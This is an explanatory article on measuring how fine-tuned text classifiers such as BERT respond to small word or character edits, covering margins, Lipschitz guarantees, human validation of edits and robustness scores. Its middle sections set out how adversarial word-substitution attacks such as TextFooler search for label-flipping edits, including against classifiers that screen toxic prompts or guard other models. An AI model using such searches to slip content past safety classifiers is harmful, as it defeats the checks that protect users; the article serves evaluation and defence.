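# Robustness to small input changes in fine-tuned text classifiers: how to measure it and why it differs between models

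## What a small input change does inside a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Since about 2018, people have usually built one from an encoder, a neural network that processes a whole text at once and gives each word or word fragment a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The encoder has already been trained on a large body of unlabelled text (pretraining), and the builder trains it further on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). People use such classifiers to detect hate speech and to sort reviews by sentiment. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) notes that they are also used to catch toxic prompts before a large language model answers them, and that many of these pipelines still ran on the original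 2018 encoder.

Builders mostly compare classifiers by accuracy on a test set, but two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can react differently when one word or character of the input changes. Here, an edit means a small change of this kind, which papers usually call a perturbation. Robustness is the degree to which predictions stay the same after edits. It matters because real input is messy. For example, *problemConquero at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) describes an encoder with a linear classifier on top, fine-tuned on raw tweets without any cleaning for a competition on detecting offensive language.

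### One sentence through the encoder

Most of the evidence on this subject concerns BERT, an encoder Google released in 2018. A sentiment classifier built on BERT might be given the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb." *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model processes such text. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments, and puts a special classification token at the front and a separator at the end. If every word of the review is in the vocabulary, this produces twelve tokens, including the full stop and the two special tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds to it a vector for the token's position and another for the segment of text it belongs to. In the smaller version of BERT, each of these vectors has 768 numbers.

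The twelve vectors then pass through twelve layers of identical design. The design is the transformer's, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Each layer has two sublayers:

- Self-attention mixes information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of weights over all the tokens in the text and outputs the weighted sum of vectors derived from them.
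- The feed-forward sublayer is a small network that processes each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position.

A residual connection adds each sublayer's input to its output, and normalisation then brings each token's vector back to a standard scale. The result is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the sublayer's input. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

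At the top, a classification head uses only the final hidden state of the classification token, not the other eleven. The head is a single linear layer. For each label, it multiplies the state's 768 numbers by 768 weights and adds up the products to get a score. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Some implementations put another small layer between the hidden state and the head, in which case what follows about the head's input applies to that layer's output.

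For a two-label task, the head adds only about 1,500 new weights to a network of 110 million. Fine-tuning trains the head from scratch and also adjusts every layer below it. This training is short. Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data three times for each task in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and report that each of their results takes at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

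### The same sentence with one word replaced

If the vocabulary contains both "superb" and "terrific", replacing one with the other changes only one of the twelve input vectors. The position and segment vectors stay the same, so that input vector changes by exactly the difference between the two word embeddings. A misspelling can change more of the input. If the tokenizer does not know "suprb", it splits the string into fragments, so one token becomes two or three and every later token moves to a new position.

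The first self-attention sublayer spreads the change to all twelve vectors, including that of the classification token. For each of the other eleven tokens, it computes a weighted sum that includes the edited position, where both the content and the weight have changed. Because the weights add up to one, the weights on all the other tokens shift a little too.

At the edited position, the residual connection adds the full original difference to the change in the attention output, which may reinforce it or partly cancel it. At the other positions, the residual connection copies the same vector in both versions, so only the attention output differs. Normalisation then rescales each vector, and the difference with it. The feed-forward sublayer can change the size or direction of the difference at each token, but it cannot move it from one token to another. Eleven more layers repeat this process.

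The representation shift at a layer is the distance between the hidden states of the original and edited texts. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) measured it across the layers of a BERT fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. In each of 500 reviews, they swapped a token for its nearest neighbour in the embedding space and kept the five swaps that moved the embeddings least. The average shift grew from layer to layer and dropped only in the last one. They think the drop occurs because fine-tuning makes the last layer more like a task-specific classifier, but this is a guess based on one model and one task. The growth shows that even the one-token edits that move the embeddings least do not necessarily fade in later layers.

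### When the label flips

Whether the label changes depends on the head. Call the classification token's final hidden state h, and let the head have weights w₁ and a constant b₁ for "positive", w₂ and b₂ for "negative". The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up, a definition that *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) writes out for any number of classes. With two classes and a positive prediction it is

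m = (w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂).

An edit that moves h by a vector δ changes the margin by (w₁ − w₂)·δ, so only the component of δ along w₁ − w₂, the head direction, affects the margin. The label flips when that component points away from the predicted class and is large enough to reverse the margin's sign.

Some numbers make this concrete. Let the head direction have length 1 and the margin be 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 88% for "positive". A shift of length 3 at right angles to the head direction leaves the margin at 2.0, and the probability does not move at all. A shorter shift, of length 2.5, that runs straight against the head direction takes the margin to −0.5. The probability of "positive" falls to 38% and the label flips. Most shifts lie somewhere in between:

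| Length of shift | Angle to the opposing direction | Margin lost | New margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 90° | 0.0 | 2.0 | stays |
| 3.0 | 60° | 1.5 | 0.5 | stays |
| 3.0 | 45° | 2.1 | −0.1 | flips |
| 2.5 | 0° | 2.5 | −0.5 | flips |

Here the margin can be negative because it always compares the originally predicted class with its best rival, even after the edit. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) also fixes the reference class, and notes that the margin can then drop below zero. In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024), the margin stops at zero, so it doesn't show how far past the boundary an edit has moved the input. With three or more labels, the original class is compared with every rival, each of which has its own direction, and the label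 flips as soon as any rival scores higher.

A prediction can also be guaranteed to stay the same without knowing the direction of the change. The guarantee uses the Lipschitz constant, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines as a bound on how much a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves that the original class keeps the top score as long as the margin is at least √2 times the Lipschitz constant times the length of the change. If the two sets of head weights in the example are equal and opposite, the head's constant is 1/√2, and the guarantee covers every shift up to length 2.0. It does not cover longer shifts, including the harmless shift of length 3 at right angles, because a bound based only on length has to allow for the worst direction.

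Two models can therefore respond differently to the same edit because their hidden states move differently or because their margins differ. Suppose an edit moves model A's hidden state by 1.0 against its head direction and model B's by 2.0, where both directions have length 1. If A has a margin of 0.8 and B has a margin of 3.0, A's prediction flips and B's does not, although B's hidden state moved twice as far. Comparing only the hidden states would wrongly suggest that B is more fragile. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that generate text, where a small change in output can hide a large shift in the hidden states, and two edits with similar effects on the output can disrupt different parts of the network.

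Raw margins do not compare well across models either. Doubling all the weights and constants of a head doubles every margin but changes no prediction, before or after an edit. Dividing the margin by the length of w₁ − w₂ removes this problem and gives the distance from h to the boundary between the labels. Hidden states also differ in scale between models, so the safest measure is the shift against the head direction divided by the distance to the boundary, with both taken from the same model. The label flips when this ratio exceeds 1.

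### The model families in the evidence

Seven families of pretrained models recur in the research. They differ in design and in training objective, the quantity that pretraining optimises.

- BERT is an encoder. Its developers hid 15% of the tokens and trained the network to recover them from the context on both sides, and also to tell whether one passage really followed another.
- RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained it for longer on 160 GB of text instead of 16, picked new words to hide each time a text came round, dropped the task about consecutive passages and switched to a tokenizer that works on bytes.
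- ELECTRA is an encoder much like BERT with a different objective. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, had a small second network replace some tokens with plausible alternatives and trained the main one to say, for every token, whether it was the original.
- DeBERTa, from He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, is an encoder that keeps the content and the position of a token in separate vectors when it computes attention. The first version trained on hidden words. The third, which He, Gao and Chen (2021), in *DeBERTaV3*, describe, took over ELECTRA's objective.
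- GPT-2 is a decoder, a transformer in which each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives its objective as predicting the next word in 40 GB of internet text.
- T5 has both an encoder and a decoder. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, pretrained it to restore missing spans of text, and it classifies by writing out the label as a word.
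- ModernBERT is the update by Warner and colleagues from December 2024. They trained it on 2 trillion tokens with 30% of them hidden, gave it a new tokenizer and moved normalisation from after each sublayer to before it.

Several of these choices change how an edit affects the output. In GPT-2, changing the last word does not change the hidden states of earlier tokens. In ModernBERT, two out of three layers restrict attention to a window of 128 tokens, so in a long document an edit affects distant tokens mainly through the other layers. T5 has no separate classification head, so its margin is the difference between the scores of competing label words.

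The pretraining objective may affect even the first step, where tokens become embeddings. The DeBERTaV3 paper argues that training a model to predict hidden words pulls the embeddings of similar tokens together, while ELECTRA's objective pushes them apart. When the networks trained on these two objectives had separate embeddings, the average cosine similarity between tokens (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.45 under the first objective and 0.02 under the second. If the paper's explanation is right, swapping a word for a near-synonym would create a larger initial difference in an ELECTRA-style model. But the averages cover pairs from a random sample of the vocabulary, not synonyms specifically, and the study did not test edited inputs.

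BERT, GPT-2 and T5 appear together here because *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) tested all three with the same eight kinds of edit. The models differ in architecture, tokenizer, training objective and pretraining data, so a difference in robustness between them does not by itself identify the cause.

### Random edits and searched edits

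How robust a model looks also depends on how the edit is chosen. Average-case robustness is robustness to random edits, which typing errors roughly are, while worst-case robustness is robustness to the most damaging edit available, which an adversary would search for.

Two models can have the same flip rate under random edits but differ widely in how often a search through all the edits finds one that flips the label. Suppose each review has ten words and each word has twenty possible replacements, which makes 200 one-word edits per review. In one model, two of the 200 edits flip the label in every review. In another, twenty of the 200 flip it in one review out of ten, and none flip it in the other nine. A random edit flips the label 1% of the time in both models, but a search through all the edits succeeds on every review in the first model and on a tenth of them in the second.

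The gap between random and worst-case changes is likely to be wide when there are many dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that, for a linear classifier in d dimensions, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case change to flip the label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already found the same factor. With 768 dimensions, √d is about 28. In the example, a random shift of length 3 would typically move the margin by only about 0.1, and flipping the label would take a random shift of length 55 or so. Searching for the worst change within a random 1% of the dimensions lowers the factor from 28 to 10.

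These figures describe random noise in a continuous space, and later tests, such as those in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018), used photographs. In a text classifier, fine-tuning has trained the network to move the hidden state along the head direction when words that bear on the label change, so replacing a word does not move it in a random direction. We therefore can't use the factor of 28 to predict the effect of one-word edits, which probably do more damage than random noise of the same length.

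A fairer comparison for text holds everything constant except the choice of replacement. *How Perturbations Propagate* compares substitutions from HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose new tokens, with random substitutions at the same positions. Even then, failing to find an edit that flips the prediction is only weak evidence that none exists, because a better search might have found one. Ruling out a flip requires either checking every permitted edit or having a guarantee like the one from the Lipschitz constant.

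## Choosing the edits and checking that they keep the label

Every robustness test needs a rule for which edits are allowed. The rule determines what the test measures and how often an edit changes the correct label. When the correct label changes, a flipped prediction is not an error.

Five kinds of edit cover most of the research:

| Edit | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random character noise | "superb" becomes "suprb" | Does the label survive typing errors? |
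| Word deletion | "the acting is superb" becomes "the acting is" | Which words does the prediction depend on? |
| Nearest token in embedding space | "ashamed" becomes "embarrassed" | Does a very small change at the input grow inside the network? |
| Synonym replacement | "superb" becomes "terrific" | Does the label depend on wording when the meaning is the same? |
| Model-guided search | whichever permitted replacement hurts the prediction most | Can any permitted edit flip the label? |

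Character noise and deletion are the easiest edits to apply identically to every model. Readers can usually understand a misspelled word, but a typo's effect on a model depends partly on the tokenizer. Deletion often removes the evidence for the label. Without "superb", the example review mentions only a thin plot, so a classifier's switch to "negative" is not an error.

The properties an edit must preserve depend on the task. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four constraints that an edit may have to meet: keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, change few characters, and avoid making a reader suspect tampering. An edit can keep the meaning and still change the label. In a task that separates modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. If the task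 is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, deleting a word can change the label.

### The nearest token, and why it may be an antonym

The token swaps of Conti and colleagues follow an exact rule. Let V be the model's vocabulary and E(t) the embedding of token t. The replacement for the token tᵢ at position i is

tᵢ′ = argmax over t in V, t ≠ tᵢ, of E(tᵢ)·E(t) / (‖E(tᵢ)‖ ‖E(t)‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity. The rule takes no account of the rest of the sentence or of the label.

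In their BERT model, the closest tokens to "ashamed" were, in order, "embarrassed", "proud", "shame" and "afraid". The rule picks "embarrassed", which is harmless, but the second choice, "proud", would have reversed the sentence's meaning. Antonyms end up close together because the model learns embeddings from context during pretraining, and antonyms occur in much the same contexts. For example, both "proud" and "ashamed" fit in "She was ___ of her son". Learning to fill such gaps does little to push the two embeddings apart, even though a sentiment label can depend on the difference between the words.

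The rule has two other drawbacks for comparing models. First, each model has its own V and E, so the same rule can give two models different edits, and a fair comparison needs one shared list of replacements. Second, when Conti and colleagues kept only the swaps that moved the embeddings least, most of them changed punctuation marks or numbers. Such swaps rarely change a review's label, but testing a model on them shows little about how it handles content words.

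Counter-fitting is one remedy for the antonyms. It adjusts a finished set of word embeddings by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined each word's 30 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space. They found no antonyms, but an average of only about 1.2 synonyms per word, of which only 0.2 fitted the word's sense in its sentence. About 27 of the 30 neighbours were neither synonyms nor antonyms nor other forms of the same word. When BERT supplied the candidates by guessing the hidden word, the average fell to 0.4 synonyms, and a few candidates were antonyms. Chiang and Lee took their synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and did not ask people to rate the other 27 words, some of which may have been acceptable substitutes.

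Taking synonyms straight from WordNet does not solve the problem either, because most words have several senses. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym for "recommend", which fits a travel warning but not a film review that says "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 substitutions made by PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet in this way, and found that only 20% matched the sense of the original word.

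### Searching for a harmful replacement

The best-known early example of a search-based test is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs only the model's output probabilities, and it works on texts that the model classifies correctly:

1. Rank the words by influence. TextFooler deletes each word w from the text X and records how far the probability of the correct label Y falls: I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w). If the deletion alone flips the label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's probability. The program then drops common function words from the list.
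2. Propose replacements. For the most influential word, it takes up to 50 neighbours from a counter-fitted space and keeps those that are similar enough and have the same part of speech.
3. Filter by similarity. It puts each candidate into the text, turns the old and new versions into vectors with a separate sentence encoder, and discards candidates that bring the cosine similarity below a threshold.
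4. Stop at a flip. If any remaining candidate flips the label, the program keeps the one with the most similar sentence and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most and moves on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples per dataset. BERT's accuracy on single sentences from film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 17% of the words changed on average. On full IMDb reviews, it fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6% of the words changed, using about 1,100 queries to the model per review. When they replaced the same share of words in the same way but chose the words at random, accuracy on the film-review sentences fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop came from how the attack selected which words to replace.

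Small details of the filter change these results a lot. In step 3, TextFooler compares each new version with the previous version rather than the original, so the text can drift one word at a time. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared each version with the original instead. The attack success rate, the share of attacked texts for which the search finds a flip, then fell from 85% to 25% on news topics and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. The threshold for word similarity also varies between papers. Jin and colleagues give 0.7, while Hauser and colleagues and Morris and colleagues say TextFooler uses 0.5.

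Two attack success rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same filters. TextFooler was reported to succeed more often than an older attack based on a genetic algorithm, but when Morris and colleagues gave both the same filters, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, with a success rate of 95% against 91% on film-review sentences. Comparing classifiers under the same attack also requires the same candidate words, thresholds and query limit for each.

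### How many attacks keep the meaning

Jin and colleagues had people check the edits made by their attack, TextFooler. Two native English speakers labelled a mix of original and attacked film-review sentences, and the labels of the two versions agreed in 92% of cases. They also rated whether each attacked sentence was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and the average score was 0.91 out of 1. But Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words. They instead asked people whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree", and TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28.

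Hauser and colleagues estimated how many successful attacks are valid. They fine-tuned BERT on news topics and Yelp reviews and ran four attacks on 1,000 texts from each dataset. For every attack, they collected 100 word pairs without context and another 100 within an 11-word fragment. Crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom with long, well-rated work histories judged on a seven-point scale whether each change preserved the meaning. Ten workers rated each pair without context, and five rated each pair in context. A substitution counted as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and an attack was valid only if all its substitutions were.

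Because the workers rated single substitutions and most attacks change several words, a calculation has to connect the two. If q is the share of valid substitutions and p(i) the share of attacks that change i words, then

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Valid substitutions (in context) | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted neighbours | 24% | about 4% |
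| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's own guesses | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | BERT's own guesses, stricter sentence filter | 3% | about 1% |

The estimate that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning is so high in large part because it raises q, the chance that a single word change is valid, to the power of the number of words changed. If q is 24%, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 6% of the time, and one that changes three words 1.4% of the time.

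The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are valid or invalid independently of each other. If some texts tolerate replacements better than others, valid substitutions cluster and the true figure is higher. In the extreme case, where all the substitutions in a text are valid or none are, 24% of three-word attacks would pass. Hauser and colleagues think the true figure is instead lower than the formula gives, partly because readers become less willing to accept a text as the number of changes grows. That is plausible, but they did not have anyone rate whole attacked texts, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look. The ratings also depended on how the question was worded. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, and Hauser and colleagues had to add a note explaining that fitting the context was not enough.

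A bigger limit is that the workers judged meaning, not the label. Replacing "Paris" with "London" in a football report changes the meaning, but the topic is still sport. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested labels directly in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They asked 378 adults to label the sentiment of short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks, without showing anyone both versions of the same text in this part of the study. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the attacked texts. The attacks differed widely:

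- TextFooler's texts got the correct label 85.9% of the time, which is not significantly different from the originals.
- PWWS reached 74.8% and BERT-Attack 71.1%.
- BAE reached only 55.4%, close to guessing between two labels.

The same participants gave TextFooler's edits only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. So an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label, and we can't read the 96% to 99% as the share of attacks that change the correct label. That reading would be badly wrong for TextFooler on short sentiment texts, though many of BAE's "successes" do seem to be texts that people would relabel too. Dyrmishi and colleagues used only sentiment data and texts of up to 50 words, so results could differ for longer texts and other tasks.

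Finding that an attack is invalid does not show that BERT is robust, although Hauser and colleagues say it is in their paper's title. A valid attack may still exist for the same text. Morris and colleagues looked for valid attacks by raising TextFooler's thresholds until raters agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning, and by adding a grammar checker. The attack success rate on BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDb and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Some of the remaining flips are hard to justify. For example, a prediction changed from negative to positive when "film" became "films" in a sentence that tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Hauser and colleagues point out that such strict thresholds also reject substitutions that their workers accepted. The share of texts with a valid flip is therefore probably higher than the reduced success rates, but how much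 higher is unknown.

### Why automatic filters let bad edits through

Most of these attacks rely on sentence encoders, which are bad at detecting when a small edit changes the meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per text with synonyms, antonyms or random words and measured the similarity to the original. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms. Even random common words kept the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, and attacks often set the minimum at around 0.85 or lower. Similarity between counter-fitted word embeddings separates antonyms from true synonyms almost perfectly, but it does little to filter out synonyms of the wrong sense. The grammar checker reported only about one error per text when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 wrong verb forms into each correct text.

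A newer attack had the same problem. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, used RoBERTa to propose replacements and worked on several partly edited texts at once. On a fact-checking dataset, their search flipped nearly every prediction of a RoBERTa classifier, and the edited texts scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how well they kept their meaning. But human judges in a shared competition rated a sample of the attack's output and found that 7% of the texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Almost all of the sample came from attacks on that classifier.

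Large language models can now write and check edits, with mixed results. Most of this work tests language models on exam-style questions, not fine-tuned classifiers, but the edits must still keep the correct answer correct, just as they must keep a classifier's label. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words with synonyms and told it to leave technical terms unchanged. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, it still changed the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities". Across 23 models, accuracy on the benchmark containing this question fell by an average of 7.7 points after synonym replacement. Kostić and colleagues describe the edits as preserving meaning but report no human check, so part of the drop may come from damaged questions.

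Language models vary in how accurately they check edits. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), three graduate-level annotators reviewed rewritten maths problems that one of two language models had approved as successful tests. They confirmed 98% of one model's approvals and 91% of the other's. A checker can also be tested on edits that are meant to fail, as Tran (2026) did in *perturber*, a library of 68 text edits. A language model rated 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning as doing so, compared with 15% of control edits that deliberately changed the content. It passed every formatting change but only 74% of word-level edits, which include typos, dropped function words and synonyms.

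### When the label should change

A classifier that predicts "positive" for every input has a flip rate of zero, the best possible score, under any edit. Over-stability is the tendency to keep a prediction after an edit that changes the correct label, for example when "the acting is superb" becomes "the acting is not superb" and the classifier still predicts "positive".

Invalid edits can hide this fault and even reverse a ranking. Suppose two sentiment classifiers get 100 reviews right, and an edit to each review reverses the correct label in 30 of them without anyone noticing:

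| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips among the 70 edits that keep the label | 5 | 14 |
| Flips among the 30 edits that reverse the label | 30 | 6 |
| Flip rate over all 100 | 35% | 20% |
| Flip rate over the 70 valid edits | 7% | 20% |
| Correct on the 30 reversed reviews | 100% | 20% |

B is worse than A on both counts, but it looks more robust over all 100 edits. A has the higher flip rate only because it classifies the reversed reviews correctly.

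Contrast sets test for over-stability directly. A contrast set groups a test text with near-copies edited just enough to change the correct label. Tran cites Gardner and colleagues (2020) for the method and classes it, like the CheckList suite, as a test of model behaviour. For the example review, the edit might replace "superb" with "dreadful" or insert "not". A model passes only if it labels every version correctly, so it can't do well by always changing its answer or by never changing it. *NumPert* (2025) applies the same idea to fact-checking. It alters numbers to make true claims false and measures how often language models then give the right verdict.

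Word-substitution attacks do not measure over-stability, because they count only predictions that change when they should stay the same. TextFooler also skips a list of words that includes "none", so it never replaces some of the words that reverse a meaning. Training on attacked texts might make over-stability worse, because these texts usually keep their original labels. If a tenth of those labels are wrong, the model learns to ignore some changes that matter. Morris and colleagues found a faint sign of harm. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences, while adding examples from their stricter version of the attack slightly raised it. But the first set had 7,382 examples and the second only 825, so label quality may not be the reason.

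### A checking procedure

These studies suggest a routine for any comparison of classifiers:

1. Sample the edited texts separately for each kind of edit, and for searched edits also for each model. *Brittlebench* (2026), a robustness test for language models, had three experts check 35 cases for each combination of benchmark and edit. That is enough to catch a badly broken edit, but even if all 35 pass, the true share of changed labels could be as high as 8% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).
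2. Mix edited and original texts and have at least three people label them. Do not show them the original label, the model's prediction or the kind of edit, and never give one person both versions of a text. The originals provide the baseline: in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people disagreed with the official label on 11% of unedited texts.
3. If meaning matters as well, ask about it separately. Show both versions with the change highlighted, and ask whether it preserves the meaning instead of whether the texts are similar.
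4. Measure agreement between the raters. A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so that 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that grade mathematical reasoning, reports 0.82 for three raters who did not know the type of attack or the model's scores. Set aside texts on which the raters reach no majority.
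5. Before scoring any model, exclude every edited text whose majority label differs from the original's. *EST-PRM* dropped its invalid cases in this way and kept 4,687 of 5,000. Excluded texts with a clear new label can go into the test for over-stability.

Language models can reduce the human work of checking that edits keep the label. *DecisionRobust* (2026) has two models answer each edited question without seeing the reference answer, and keeps the question only if both give that answer. People then review every remaining text edit. The filter probably also removes some valid edits that confuse both models, which would make the final test easier than it should be.

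When edits are random, the same invalid edits can be excluded for every model. A search produces different edited texts for each model, so the share of invalid edits can differ. Suppose the search flips the prediction on 80% of texts for each of two models, but raters find that the edit kept the label in three quarters of those cases for one model and half for the other. The confirmed success rates are then 60% and 40%. These are lower bounds, because the search stops at the first flip, and continuing might have found a valid edit. When raters reject an edit, the search should resume on that text with the rejected edit excluded.

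## Scoring how far predictions change

After raters remove the invalid edits, each remaining input has one prediction for the original text and one for the edited text. Researchers summarise these pairs of predictions with several scores, which can rank two classifiers in opposite orders.

Suppose a classifier labels C of N inputs correctly before the edits. The edits turn h of its right answers wrong (harm) and g of its wrong answers right (gain). They also change o wrong answers to different wrong answers, where o = 0 if there are only two labels. Clean accuracy is a = C/N. The accuracy of guessing, c, is 0.5 when there are two equally common classes.

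In a hypothetical example, two models classify the same 1,000 inputs from two balanced classes. Model A gets 950 inputs right. After the edits, 75 of those answers are wrong, and 5 of its 50 errors have become right. Model B gets 800 right. After the edits, 90 of those are wrong, and 60 of its 200 errors have become right.

| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under edits, a′ | (C − h + g) / N | 88% | 77% | A |
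| Absolute drop | a − a′ = (h − g) / N | 7 points | 3 points | B |
| Relative robustness | a′ / a | 0.926 | 0.963 | B |
| Chance-corrected retention | (a′ − c) / (a − c) | 0.844 | 0.900 | B |
| Flip rate | (h + g + o) / N | 8% | 15% | A |
| Attack success rate | h / C | 7.9% | 11.3% | A |

The last row treats the edits as the output of an attack.

### Why the scores disagree

The absolute drop depends on the difference between h and g. Model B loses 90 right answers, but the 60 it gains offset two thirds of that loss. Model A gains only 5. The flip rate adds h and g, so it counts every one of these changes. If the edits keep the correct label, no prediction should change, and B's 60 gains are as much a sign of instability as its 90 losses. A also has higher accuracy under edits, but mostly because it was more accurate to begin with. B does better only on the scores that compare a model with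 its own clean accuracy.

Those scores tend to make weak models look more robust than they are. Suppose an edit flips every prediction with the same probability p, whether it was right or wrong. With two labels, a model's accuracy a then falls by p(2a − 1). If p is 10% for three models, they are equally unstable, but their scores differ. A model with 95% accuracy loses 9 points, for a relative robustness of 0.905. A model with 80% accuracy loses 6 points and scores 0.925, and a model that guesses at random loses nothing and scores 1.

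Chance-corrected retention removes this advantage. Under the same assumption, it equals 1 − 2p for any model that does better than guessing, so both models would score 0.8. B still scores higher in the example because its flips are not spread evenly. The edits change 30% of its wrong answers but only 11% of its right ones. This can easily happen, since wrong answers often have small margins. The correction is also unstable near chance. A model whose accuracy falls from 52% to 51% has a retention of only 0.5. If the classes are unbalanced, c should be the share of the largest class, because a model can reach that accuracy by always predicting that class.

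The attack success rate does not count gains, and its denominator varies between papers. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) first describes the rate as a share of all labelled sentences but then calculates it over the correctly classified ones. Dividing by all inputs would give A 7.5% and B 9.0%. The gap would shrink from 3.4 points to 1.5 because B's 200 original errors would count as failed attacks.

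For searched edits, the attack success rate often equals 1 minus relative robustness, which *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) reports as the performance drop rate. Attacks such as TextFooler skip inputs that the model already gets wrong, so g is zero and the drop rate equals h/C, the attack success rate. In one of the paper's tests, TextFooler cut a classifier's accuracy on film-review sentences from 93.4% to 6.6%, so both scores are 92.9%. The two scores differ for random edits because these also turn some wrong answers right.

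A low flip rate can also come from bias, as it does for a classifier that always predicts "positive". *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports a milder case in guard models, which are language models that check whether another model's answers are safe. Each guard model was trained to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. When the target was the paraphrases' average score, the larger models flipped on only 14% of borderline answers, compared with 29% under the paper's recommended target. But averaging pushed scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell by 0.7% of its original value. Under the recommended target, it rose by 2.75%.

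The number of edits per input also affects the score. Pinneri and Louizos count an answer as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different label. If each edit flips a prediction 5% of the time, independently of the others, a set of ten edits contains at least one flip 40% of the time. Models that give varying answers to the same text need a further control, because some of their predictions would change without any edit. *JevAdvBench* (2026) sets a noise floor for this reason. A fine-tuned encoder normally gives the same output for the same text, so it doesn't need this control.

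If a paper reports N, C, h, g and o, readers can calculate every score in the table. Accuracy before and after the edits gives only the difference between h and g, so it is not enough to calculate them all.

### The power of a single word

Xu and colleagues built two scores based on changing a single word. They found that 17% to 67% of successful attacks on BERT by three earlier methods had changed only one word, depending on the method and dataset. They therefore asked which words can flip a prediction on their own.

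Let D⁺ be the set of training sentences that a classifier labels correctly and V its vocabulary. A word w can flip a sentence if putting w in place of one of the sentence's words, at any position, makes the prediction wrong. The two scores are:

- κ(w), the single-word flip capability of w: the share of sentences in D⁺ that w can flip.
- ρ, the classifier's robustness to single-word changes: the share of all sentence–word pairs in which the word cannot flip the sentence.

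The two scores are related by ρ = 1 − (average of κ over all words in V). This follows from a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each word, where a cell is 1 if the word can flip the prediction for that sentence and 0 if it can't. The average of a column is that word's κ, and ρ is the share of zeros in the whole table. For example, if three words have κ values of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, then ρ is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

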